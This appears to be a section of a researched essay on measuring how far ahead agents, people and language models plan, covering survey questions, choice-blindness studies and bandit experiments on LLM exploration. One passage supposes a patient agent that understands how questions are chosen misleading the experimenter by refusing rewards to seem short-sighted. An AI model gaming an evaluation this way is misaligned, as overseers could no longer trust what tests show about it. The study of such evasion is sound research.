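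Sales records rarely allow this calculation, because they don't show what future price customers expected. In a survey, the experimenter states the future price, but the method still depends on people believing it and taking it into account.

The same approach would work for the agent that sends jobs to a familiar tool. The experimenter could offer it a permanent licence for the new tool, announce next month's price, and find the most it would pay today. Changing next month's price and finding that maximum again would show how much weight the agent gives to next month.

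### Environments and conversations as questions

Questions can be nonverbal. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat watching an agent act as a way to elicit its preferences. Their prior covers the agent's rewards and can extend to its discount factor. They take the environment as given and leave open how to choose it.

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the observer chooses the situations in which it watches an expert act. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) describes a learner that repeatedly picks a new environment, watches the expert act in it, and uses the result to pick the next one. In the formula for expected information gain, the environment takes the place of q, and the expert's path through it takes the place of y.

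For example, suppose an agent can collect only one of two rewards. One is worth 1 and is two steps away. The other is worth 5, and the observer can put it at any distance. The observer first puts both rewards two steps away, so the agent's choice shows which it prefers when patience makes no difference. The observer then moves the larger reward further away until the agent stops going to it.

An agent with γ = 0.7 goes to the larger reward when it is up to six steps away, and so does an agent that counts rewards equally for six steps and ignores any beyond that. If the larger reward is raised to 10, the discounting agent will travel up to eight steps for it, while the other agent will still travel no more than six. Moving the reward shows how far ahead the agent's concern extends, and enlarging it shows whether that concern fades gradually or stops at a fixed point. An observer who only watched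 the agent in its usual surroundings might never see the reward move or grow.

Building new environments to test a doctor or a commuter is hard, but building them for a piece of software is easy. The observer can run the software in hundreds of small artificial environments, chosen so that the remaining explanations predict different paths. However, the software may behave differently there than in the setting the observer cares about.

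With people, it is usually easier to hold a conversation. A language model can turn an abstract choice between options into an ordinary question and interpret an answer that isn't a plain yes or no. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) divides the work between a probabilistic model, which maintains an estimate of the user's preferences and selects the most informative comparison, and a language model, which identifies the relevant features and puts the comparison into words.

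Fluent questions aren't necessarily informative. If a language model asks "Do you like chocolate?" and "Is chocolate your favourite?", agents A, B and C will all answer yes, so the answers won't distinguish them. A better approach is to have the model propose many questions, estimate how each kind of user would answer, and keep the question with the highest expected gain. The choice is only as good as those estimates. If the model assumes that everyone who avoids champagne dislikes it, it will estimate no gain from asking how many evenings the person is planning for.

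The wording can also change the answer. The neutral-sounding question "Three boxes in ten contain champagne. Would you open one?" states the odds, which removes the pessimism that the questioner may be trying to detect. Someone designing such a system could have it mark which facts each question gives away and ask the revealing questions later.

### When the true explanation is missing

Expected information gain depends on the explanations the experimenter has thought of. Suppose the experimenter considers only agents A and B, but the agent is really C. The experimenter asks the two questions that separate A from B perfectly. C answers both as A would, refusing the prize of 40 on one trial and trying the prize of 20 over 30 trials. If the experimenter assumes that agents slip on 10 per cent of answers, the odds in favour of A are now 81 to 1. The experimenter concludes that the agent strongly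 prefers chocolate, when it actually has a modest liking for chocolate and a mistaken belief about champagne.

Asking either question again would make matters worse, because each further answer would raise the experimenter's confidence in A. Rainforth and colleagues warn that this kind of method accounts for uncertainty within the model but not doubt about the model. When the model is wrong, the method can keep selecting similar questions and produce poor data. Their extreme example is fitting a straight line. The most informative measurements for a line are always at the two ends of the range, so the experimenter never collects the data in the middle that would show if the true relationship is a curve.

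An experimenter who uses only very long tasks and single trials will learn little about an agent that looks five steps ahead. The longest available task often looks like the best test when the experimenter considers only two possibilities, an agent that looks one step ahead and a fully patient one.

A prior with too narrow a range also causes problems. When Ahn and colleagues began testing patients with substance use disorders, they set the highest possible k at 0.1, which corresponds to money losing half its value in ten days. Some patients' estimates reached that limit, so the researchers raised it to 1 after the first 15 patients. Estimates at the edge of the range are easy to notice, but a prior that is wrong in the middle of its range is harder to spot, and it also affects which questions the method selects. Sloman, Cavagnaro and colleagues examine this problem in *How to know what you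 should know*.

Searching for the one correct model of discounting may not help. Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues (2016), in *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting*, used adaptive questions to compare six popular models and found that each failed to describe some participants. An experimenter who fits the same model to everyone will therefore misjudge some of them. A narrow margin of error doesn't prevent this, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

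Experimenters can guard against a missing explanation by including a few questions with an expected gain of zero. With only A and B under consideration, stating the odds in the original ten-trial task is such a question, because both would refuse the second option. C tries it, and if C does so on several repetitions, slips are no longer a plausible cause, so the experimenter knows that an explanation is missing. Questions like this can't help choose between the explanations, which all predict the same answer, but they are the clearest test of whether all of them are wrong.

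Adaptive questions can also give the agent a reason to mislead the experimenter. Toubia and colleagues note that people who will actually receive one of their choices could misstate their preferences early on to get more attractive offers later. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice if people don't know how the method selects questions. One remedy is to decide before the session which question will count for payment, and to ask it at the end if it hasn't come up.

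In a test of foresight, a patient agent that understands how the questions are chosen has a reason to give up a good option now to influence later questions, but a completely myopic agent does not. The patient agent could turn down every delayed reward until the experimenter offered a very large one, and its early answers would look like those of an agent with a short horizon.

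## Asking people about what they have not tried

Most of the questions in the previous section asked the agent to make a choice. An experimenter can also ask people what they expect from the untried option, what they would do with more time, and why they stick with what they know. These questions are easy to ask, but they help only if people with different reasons give different answers and those answers are accurate.

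### Five questions

Four people do the ten-trial chocolate task, with the second option pictured here as a closed box offered each evening, and all of them refuse the box. The first has a strong preference for chocolate (c = 18), while the other three have c = 10. The second looks only one step ahead. The third is patient but puts the chance of champagne at 5 per cent, where everyone else puts it at 30 per cent. The fourth is patient but dislikes uncertainty so much that trying the box feels like a loss of 25. We assume for now that all four answer honestly and know their own minds.

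All four can truthfully answer the question "Why do you choose chocolate?" by saying that they like it. One may add that the box is probably empty, but the experimenter can't count on them to mention it.

If asked "How good do you expect the other option to be?", all four can answer "not as good as chocolate", because even a 30 per cent chance of champagne is worth only 6. It is better to ask for a number, such as "Out of 100 boxes like this, how many hold champagne?", because the pessimist says 5 and the others say 30.

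*"Would you try it if you had a hundred more occasions?"* Over 100 trials the patient threshold is about 19.5, so even the person with c = 18 says yes. The pessimist would expect to gain about 40 and the person who dislikes uncertainty would expect to gain 293, so they also say yes. Only the person who looks one step ahead says no, and even they might say yes, because the question draws attention to later evenings that they normally overlook. A "no" is therefore more informative than a "yes", although someone with c above 19.5 would also say no.

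Everyone answers yes to "Would you switch if you knew it was better?" unless habit or a switching cost holds them back. The experimenter can learn more by asking about something of middling value, such as a cake worth 12 to each of them. As with the earlier sure reward of 12, only the person with the strong preference would stay with chocolate.

*"What would you pay to find out what is in the box before you choose?"* For a patient person who would otherwise stay with chocolate, finding out is worth p(20 − c) on each of the ten trials. The total over all ten is 6 for the person with the strong preference, 5 for the pessimist and 30 for the person who dislikes uncertainty. The person who looks one step ahead counts only the present trial and would pay 3.

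| Question | Strong preference | Short horizon | Pessimistic belief | Dislike of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why chocolate? | I like it | I like it | I like it | I like it |
| How many boxes in 100 hold champagne? | 30 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Would you try it with 100 occasions? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would you switch if it was better? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would you switch for a cake worth 12? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
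| What would you pay to find out? | 6 | 3 | 5 | 30 |

Only the question about payment identifies dislike of uncertainty. A patient person with c = 10 and no such dislike would open the box anyway and expect to gain 23, so being told first would be worth only 7 more. Someone who dislikes uncertainty is less willing to try the box but more willing to pay for the answer. The experimenter can also use this question to detect a short horizon by asking it twice, once for five trials and once for ten. The three patient people would pay twice as much for ten, while the one who looks one step ahead would pay 3 both times.

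Anderson (2012) looked for this pattern in the laboratory. For each of six bandit tasks with two options, people stated a Gittins index, which measures how much an option is worth trying, and a price for learning the option's true average. Their indices were lower than optimal and their prices were higher. According to *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001), neither hyperbolic discounting nor ordinary risk aversion fits this combination. Dislike of uncertainty does not fit perfectly, because it predicts that people's errors will vary with small changes in the mean and variance of the rewards, but the errors varied only with the length of the task. Anderson suggests that people also took shortcuts in a difficult calculation.

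### What beliefs add to choices

In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski makes a general case for asking people what they expect. He argues that choices alone can't separate preferences from expectations, because many combinations of the two lead to the same choice. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible because ordinary people would have to solve the same problems of inference that economists struggle with.

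One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and both players get nothing if the other player refuses. Many proposers offer half, which researchers have taken as a sign of fairness. Manski imagines proposers who care either about their own payoff or about both players' payoffs, and who hold one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of these six types of proposer offer half.

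Asking proposers how likely they think each offer is to be accepted would often show whether they are selfish or fair. If they think even a tiny offer has a 50% chance of acceptance, the selfish ones offer a quarter and the fair ones offer half. If they think acceptance is certain only when they offer everything, the selfish ones offer half and the fair ones two thirds. But if they think acceptance becomes certain at half and drops quickly below it, both kinds offer half, and knowing their belief doesn't help distinguish them. The chocolate task has the same limitation, because someone who correctly answers "30 boxes" may still have either a strong preference or a short horizon.

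Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, used people's stated beliefs to estimate how much weight they give the future. They studied 566 households in rural Odisha, India, where a small-loans organisation offered insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. About half bought one. Months before the offer, interviewers asked people to hold up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch malaria in the next year with no net, an untreated net or a treated one. About three quarters answered that malaria was certain without a net or that regular use of a treated net would remove the risk. A low opinion of nets therefore can't explain most of the refusals.

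Differences in belief also helped the researchers measure patience. Two households in the same circumstances face the same price for a net, but one expects it to give more protection later. If that household is much more likely to buy, households must care a good deal about later benefits. As in the methods for analysing past choices, the future benefit varies while the present price stays the same. Mahajan and colleagues also asked people to choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. About a quarter gave inconsistent answers, which the researchers treated as an imperfect sign of present bias.

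They estimated that about a third of the households were consistent over time, about half were present-biased without foreseeing it, and the remaining sixth were present-biased and foresaw it. On top of ordinary discounting, those who didn't foresee their bias multiplied all future benefits by about 0.06, and those who did multiplied them by about 0.16. On average, people expected a working man's episode of malaria to cost 2,919 rupees. At a weight of 0.06, preventing one certain episode is worth about 175 rupees today, almost exactly the price of a single net (173 rupees).

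A weight that low is hard to take literally and may partly reflect obstacles the model leaves out. The method also assumes that a belief about malaria affects a household's choice only by changing what the household expects to happen. That assumption fails if worrying about malaria is unpleasant in itself, or if people who don't want to spend the money persuade themselves that a net wouldn't help. It would also fail for someone who dislikes uncertainty, because being unsure already makes them feel worse.

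Asking people what they expect to *do* has told researchers less about patience. In *On the Use of Expectations Data in Estimating Structural Dynamic Choice Models*, van der Klaauw (2011) used a survey that asked trained teachers in the United States what work they would be doing at age 30. Adding their answers to a model of their careers reduced the margins of error by about 5 per cent on average. But van der Klaauw fixed the discount factor at 0.9 in advance, so the answers improved the estimates of other preferences and did not measure the teachers' horizons.

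### Answers that cost nothing

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two.

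An overstatement of that size can make a strong preference look like a dislike of uncertainty. The person with c = 18 would pay 6 to find out what is in the box but might say 12. Someone with c = 16 who doesn't try the box because of a slight dislike of uncertainty would truthfully say 12. Asking about five trials and then ten avoids part of the problem, because a person who always doubles the true figure will still give two answers in the right ratio.

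Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a sum, so "Would you pay 5?" is a safer question than "How much would you pay?" Researchers also warn people about the bias beforehand, a method called "cheap talk", and adjust answers for how certain people say they are. Where possible, the experimenter can avoid the problem by actually selling the information. People can also promise to try something new without having to do it, so their answers about a hundred more occasions should be treated with similar caution.

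Experimenters can also pay people for accurate beliefs. Under a *quadratic scoring rule*, a person who reports a probability q loses (1 − q)² of a prize if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q = p. With a prize of $10, the pessimist who believes 0.05 but reports 0.30 to seem reasonable expects to lose an extra 62.5 cents.

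Under this rule, someone who dislikes risk can narrow the gap between the two payments by reporting a probability closer to one half, so a dislike of risk may hide a pessimistic belief. The experimenter must also open the box to settle the payment, which shows the person what is inside. Settling after the last choice keeps this from affecting any choices.

### Predicting one's own enjoyment

Anyone can check whether a box contains champagne, but only the person who eats an unfamiliar dish can report how much they enjoyed it. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings *affective forecasting* and have often found that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them.

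How much a wrong forecast matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If someone refuses raw fish because they wrongly expect to hate it, their forecast explains the refusal but is a poor guide to whether they would be better off trying it. People are especially likely to underestimate how much they would like options they have avoided, as in the fruit-buying experiment.

An experimenter can measure this error by asking people to predict how much they will enjoy several untried dishes, then serving them a random selection to rate. If the predictions average 4 out of 10 and the later ratings average 6, people are underrating the unfamiliar dishes by 2 points. Serving only the dishes they choose would leave out the ones they underrate most. Paying people for accurate predictions doesn't work well here, because they can give false ratings that match their predictions.

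### Explanations after the fact

People may also be wrong about why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. Later experiments on choice blindness tested whether people would explain a choice they had never made. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues discuss these experiments as evidence about introspection.

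In the original experiment, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive and explained why. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and that 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that their explanations for the swapped faces did not differ significantly from their other explanations in certainty, detail or emotion.

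People who don't mention that their answer was changed may still hold their original preference. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate faces, then showed them their ratings with some changed by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed nearly 41 per cent of the changes. But when they later learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3 per cent of cases.

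Many people in these experiments may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs, with eight swaps each. People reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 92 per cent after the experiment, when the researchers asked them to pick out the swapped trials. Their pupils also widened more after swaps they hadn't reported than after ordinary trials. In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, the total was only 72 per cent, so some swaps probably did go unnoticed.

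These results make people look more self-aware but don't make their explanations more trustworthy. Ten people in the first experiment reported no swaps at the time, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Nine of the ten assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People can therefore produce a plausible reason because someone asks for one, even when they know it is false. This mainly undermines the question "Why do you choose this?", because asking for a probability or a price doesn't require people to know what caused their choice.

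Van der Klaauw warns that people may report beliefs that fit what they have already done. Someone who has ordered the same dish for years may justify the habit by saying that the other dishes are probably bad. Mahajan and colleagues reduced this risk by asking households about malaria before anyone offered them a net. With a long-standing habit, it is too late to ask before the first choice, but the experimenter can introduce a new option and ask about it before the person accepts or refuses it. The question may make people think harder about the choice, so the experimenter should ask only a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' choices.

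### Confidence about now and confidence about later

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are that they chose correctly. That question is ambiguous when a choice involves exploring, because the best choice for the next reward may not be the best for the total. Solopchuk and Dayan (2025), in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, asked about the two separately. In two experiments, 250 people played the Horizon Task. After the first free choice in each long game, they rated how confident they were that it would bring a higher payoff on that turn, and how confident they were that it would bring a higher total over all six turns.

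Solopchuk and Dayan expected people who chose a less familiar, worse-looking machine to be more confident about the total than about the next payoff. This difference had appeared in an earlier result from 100 people, but it did not appear in the published experiments, even though people explored more in the longer games. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to describe their strategies, and only six out of 100 mentioned exploring or seeking information.

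The researchers suggest that people explore without being aware that exploring has a long-term advantage. If so, someone may take the future into account when making a choice but not mention it when explaining that choice, and an interviewer would wrongly conclude that the person has a short horizon.

The wording may also have hidden some awareness. In the chocolate task, a patient person with c = 10 who opens the box has a 30 per cent chance of a better reward on that trial. The chance of a higher total over ten trials is also 30 per cent, because opening the box raises the total only if it holds champagne. Trying is still the right choice, since the possible gain of 100 is much larger than the possible loss of 10. A person who understood this could honestly give the same confidence rating for the single trial and for the total. People in the Horizon Task may have answered in a similar way.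 It would be clearer to ask which choice would earn more *on average* if they played the same game many times.

### Two hundred dinners

One example is a student who has eaten out about 200 times near campus, nearly always at one of four restaurants, and always orders the same dish at each. The student has never tried a new place alone. A friend suggested every first visit. After one of these visits, the student gave up a favourite ramen for the new restaurant's shawarma and ate the shawarma for the next 50 meals.

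When asked why, the student says the food is good, which is true but doesn't explain the lack of exploration. The switch to shawarma shows that ramen was not an informed preference and that habit alone was not holding the student back. The interviewer could then ask how many of 20 untried dishes nearby the student would probably like more than the current favourite. If the answer is two, trying one dish at the start of 200 dinners would have an expected gain of about 20 points and an expected loss of 4.5, even if a better dish were only 1 point better out of 10 and a worse one made a dinner 5 points worse. Pessimism is therefore not enough to explain the student's behaviour.

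To check for a dislike of uncertainty, the interviewer could ask how much the student would pay for a small taste before ordering. A high price would suggest that the student avoids new dishes because they don't know how they taste. The question about a hundred more dinners is harder to interpret, because the student may answer, "Yes, I'll try something next time", and may have said the same at every previous dinner.

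Present bias can produce this answer. Suppose someone with c = 10 in the ten-trial chocolate task gives half weight to everything after the present trial. Opening the box now means losing 4 on this trial and gaining an expected 3 on each of the nine later trials, so it is worth −4 + 0.5 × 27 = 9.5. Opening it next time is worth 0.5 × (−4 + 24) = 10. The person prefers to wait, makes the same calculation on the next trial, and never opens the box. It is not clear how common this is. *Does a bias toward the present influence exploratory choice?* reports three experiments that found no evidence of present bias reducing exploration, though the materials may not have induced present bias.

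The interviewer can test for procrastination by offering to order an unfamiliar dish now for the student's next visit, with no chance to change it. In the chocolate task, the person who keeps postponing would accept such an offer, while people with a strong preference, a pessimistic belief or a severe dislike of uncertainty would refuse. The person who looks one step ahead would not care either way. But accepting doesn't show that people know they procrastinate. Mahajan and colleagues found that a contract to pay in advance for re-treating nets with insecticide was more popular with households in Odisha that did not foresee their own present bias than with those that did.

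## Behavioural tests of exploration in language models

An experimenter can put the same choice to a language model hundreds of times from the same starting point, changing one word or number each time. This helps separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in people. Most experiments so far use bandit tasks written as text. The prompt describes the options, gives the rewards from earlier rounds and tells the model to earn as much as possible in total.

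A person who takes a smaller reward now may want it sooner. A model that does so after being told to maximise the total reward is failing at its task, so limited planning is a more likely explanation than steep discounting. Some other explanations rarely apply to people, such as copying whatever appears most often in the prompt.

### Dropping the best option for good

This work starts from *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, March 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models were given five buttons, one of which paid out 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. The prompt stated the number of rounds, usually 100.

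The researchers looked for runs in which the model stopped choosing the best button altogether. With the simplest prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 did this in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs, much like a greedy learner. A standard algorithm called UCB, one of the optimistic learners described earlier, rarely did. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, spreading their choices almost evenly over all five buttons.

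The only combination that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and gave a summary of each button's plays and average reward instead of the raw list of results. Without the summary, the same prompt failed. Like the visual cues in the Mars robot task, the summary gave GPT-4 no new reason to care about later rounds, so part of its difficulty was probably keeping track of the evidence.

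*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, April 2025) reported similar failures in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the models had ten buttons and 50 rounds and were allowed to reason, the smallest tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. The models tried almost no new buttons after the first ten rounds.

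Schmied and colleagues then wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it strongly favoured the best button it had already seen. Both models stick to one option, the smallest because it copies the most frequent choice and the largest because it compares the rewards it has seen and ignores untried buttons.

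### What reasoning changes

In May 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared several models with people on two tasks. In the first, 45 people and the models chose between two options for ten rounds at a time. In the second, 31 people and the models chose among four options for 300 rounds, while the average rewards drifted up and down. The researchers fitted a model in which agents tend to choose the option with the highest value of

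expected reward + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if it was the last choice, otherwise 0).

Here φ measures directed exploration as the number of points of expected reward the agent would give up for one more point of uncertainty (standard deviation). The last term accounts for any tendency to repeat choices. People had a φ of 1.1 in the first task and 0.9 in the second.

| Model | Two options, little or no reasoning | Two options, more reasoning | Four options, little or no reasoning | Four options, more reasoning |
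|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.3 | 0.1 | −8.0 | −10.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.1 | 1.7 | −6.1 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 | 2.6 | −4.4 | −3.5 |
| o3-mini | 1.2 | 2.6 | −6.6 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 | 1.1 | −4.2 | −2.9 |

With two options, reasoning raised φ in every model. But every game had ten rounds, so φ may include a liking for the unknown for its own sake, and the increase doesn't show that the models were planning further ahead.

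The extra exploration didn't always improve scores, either. Compared with always choosing the better option, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 11.0 points per ten-round game without reasoning and 15.7 with it. DeepSeek-V3's loss rose from 10.9 to 16.6. These models may have been following a rule of thumb, such as "try the uncertain option", without working out how much the information would help over ten rounds.

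UCB scored −10.0 in the four-option task, although its rule explicitly favours options it has tried less, so a strongly negative value there does not necessarily indicate a dislike of uncertainty. The fitted model assumes a learner who knows that rewards drift and therefore becomes less sure of an option the longer it goes untried. An agent that assumes rewards are fixed has no reason to recheck such an option, so it appears to avoid uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language models, like UCB, committed early as though the rewards were fixed. If so, their negative values came from a mistaken belief about the rewards.

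Reasoning still helped most models in the harder task. It cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's total loss over 300 rounds from 3,686 points to 1,504, which was about the same as people's. When the researchers did not allow for habit, their estimate of people's φ in this task fell from 0.9 to 0.2, so an evaluator who ignores repetition could badly underestimate how much an agent seeks information.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (February 2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues measured gathering evidence separately from using it. They tested 46 people and a wide range of models, including GPT-5, on the four-button task described earlier. In eight models tested at two levels of reasoning, more reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0 points.

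Every model sampled worse than people. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5's choice of what to sample hardly depended on the evidence so far. A model can be bad at choosing informative options even when it loses nothing by choosing them.

Larger benchmarks test these two abilities together. In *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, February 2026), more than 15 models had to discover the hidden rules of environments such as a simulated power grid. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 44 per cent of tasks. A model could fail by exploring too little or by inferring the wrong rule from what it saw.

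### What training changes

Schmied and colleagues also trained their models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the points they earned, and found that this increased exploration. Chen, Chen and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion in *When Greedy Wins* (September 2025). They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, either by having them copy worked examples of UCB or by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. The trained models scored about as well as standard bandit algorithms, even in games six times as long as those in training.

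Much of the gain came from better exploitation. The trained models were *more* likely than the originals to abandon the best option early and never return, which average scores alone would not show. The two studies are compatible, because a model can learn to try more options and still give up on each too soon.

One form of training gave the model a point whenever its choice matched UCB's. A calculation suggests why this could teach greediness. UCB, as Chen and colleagues use it, picks the option with the highest value of

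average reward so far + 0.5 × √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. In their example prompt, after 20 rounds, the leading option has an average of 1.015 from seven tries and the runner-up 0.790, also from seven. The others have lower averages and between one and three tries each. UCB's scores for the top two are 1.34 and 1.12. If the leader's average stays the same, UCB will choose it in all of the remaining 30 rounds of a 50-round game, exactly as a greedy learner would. A model can thus match UCB most of the time without learning when to explore.

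This reward also depends only on the current choice. A model trained on it can learn some exploratory behaviour even though points from later rounds never affected its training. Exploration in a familiar kind of task is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs the future. The example prompt doesn't mention how many rounds remain, so a model trained on such prompts can't learn to use that number.

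### Settling on one peer

AI systems increasingly delegate work to one another, so the options they choose between can be other models. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 as delegators. In each of 50 rounds, the model sent an arithmetic question to one of two peers, one of which answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each peer and how well each had done.

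In most of each model's 30 runs, the delegator settled on one peer within a few rounds and then used it almost exclusively. This was often the worse peer. UCB usually favoured the better peer but kept checking the other.

A delegator could choose the worse peer here without being myopic. Even if it used each peer 25 times, the worse one would have more correct answers about one time in five. The early commitment is stronger evidence of myopia, since a few results are almost no help in detecting a gap of ten percentage points. A strong preference for one peer's name can't explain the early commitment, because then all the runs would have ended with the same peer. The pattern fits a greedy learner that follows its first few results, but the experiment didn't vary the number of rounds, so it can't show whether the models would have explored more with more rounds left.

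### When an option's name is enough

Names do matter in other tasks. In *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on games with three options and ten rounds. In the main version, each option always gave the same number of points (75, 50 or 25), so trying it once revealed its value. The prompt included the total number of rounds and the current round number.

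The researchers changed only the names of the options. Some names were random strings, such as "f4tjo5". Others ranked the options, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward", or described real things, such as clothes for a given climate. With meaningful names, they ran the game once with the names matching the rewards and once with the best and worst names swapped.

The table shows each model's loss, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst, in the clothing version of the game. Trying each option once and then keeping the best loses 75 of a possible 500 points, a loss of 0.15.

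| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, correct | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, swapped | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Clothes, suited to the climate | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clothes, swapped | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Qwen tried all three options in every run when their names were random strings, but an average of only 1.2 when the names gave their correct ranks and 1.3 when the ranks were swapped. The rewards and the number of rounds were the same each time, so a short horizon alone can't explain why Qwen usually stuck to one option when the names were meaningful. The wording gave it a pessimistic belief about the other options.

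That belief is often reasonable. With correct names, Qwen and OLMo did better than UCB, which ignores names and has to try every option. In ordinary use, a tool called "search_deprecated" is probably worse than its replacement.

A prior belief and a short horizon can also combine to keep a model from exploring. Suppose a model has tried "Highest Reward", received 25 points and has nine rounds left. It thinks another option pays either 75 or nothing. A patient model should try that option if it thinks the chance of 75 is above about 5 per cent, while a model that plans one round at a time needs a chance above one third. So a patient model would stay with "Highest Reward" only if it were nearly certain that the names were accurate, while a short-sighted model would stay even if it trusted them only moderately. An experimenter could separate the effects of belief and horizon by keeping the swapped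 names and changing the number of rounds.

OLMo tried only 1.2 options on average, even with random strings. But it explored much more when the researchers subtracted 100 from every reward, which made the rewards −25, −50 and −75. In a farming version with random strings, its loss fell from 0.47 to 0.14. In another test, they forced the first choice and set its reward anywhere from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative reward than after a positive one.

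Austin and colleagues suggest that the text the models learned from led them to expect rewards on a certain scale. A model that expected unfamiliar options to give rewards of about zero, and planned only one round ahead, would behave in much the same way, keeping any option with a positive reward and leaving any with a negative one. A patient model with the same expectation would usually keep looking even after a small positive reward. These results are therefore compatible with a short horizon in OLMo, though a habit of treating negative numbers as failures would also explain them.

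Gemini was much less sensitive to names, except in the clothing game. In one run in a cold climate, it had received 25 points for a flannel shirt and 50 for a T-shirt, and had never tried the tank top, which was worth 75. It went back to the flannel, dismissing the tank top in its written reasoning as unsuitable for the cold. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, so small differences may be due to chance, but the largest effects of swapping are far too big to be.

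### Predicting choices without reproducing them

Binz and colleagues created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on human choices from 160 experiments, including the Horizon Task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether Centaur behaves like the people whose choices it was trained on.

They first gave Centaur a person's choices and results so far and had it predict the person's next choice, which it did about as well as a model designed for learning tasks. They then let Centaur play the games itself, so that its history contained only its own choices. Centaur didn't reproduce the effect of the horizon, and its choices didn't improve during long games as much as people's do.

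A model can predict people's choices well and still behave differently from them. Suppose someone chooses option A for 50 rounds and then, after the rewards change, option B for another 50. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a player who followed this rule would never switch. Similarly, a model can predict many choices in the Horizon Task from which machine a person has settled on, without using the number of choices left.

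An assistant that accurately predicts its user's everyday choices may be wrong about what the user would do with more time ahead. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine, a measure that doesn't separate directed from random exploration. To study a model's own horizon, an evaluator has to let the model make the choices and then compare them across games of different lengths.

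### Three causes that resemble a short horizon

A language model may fail to work out what information is worth, even if it weights every round's reward equally. Correct reasoning doesn't always lead it to explore. Schmied and colleagues found that their models' written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but 64 per cent of the choices that followed correct reasoning were greedy.

An evaluator can test for this by offering the model a free look at the untried option before the current choice. Even a model that plans only one step ahead should accept, because the look may improve its next reward. A model that declines is failing to value the information, whatever its horizon. If the model accepts the free look but won't give up a small reward for a look that would help only on later rounds, a short horizon is more likely.

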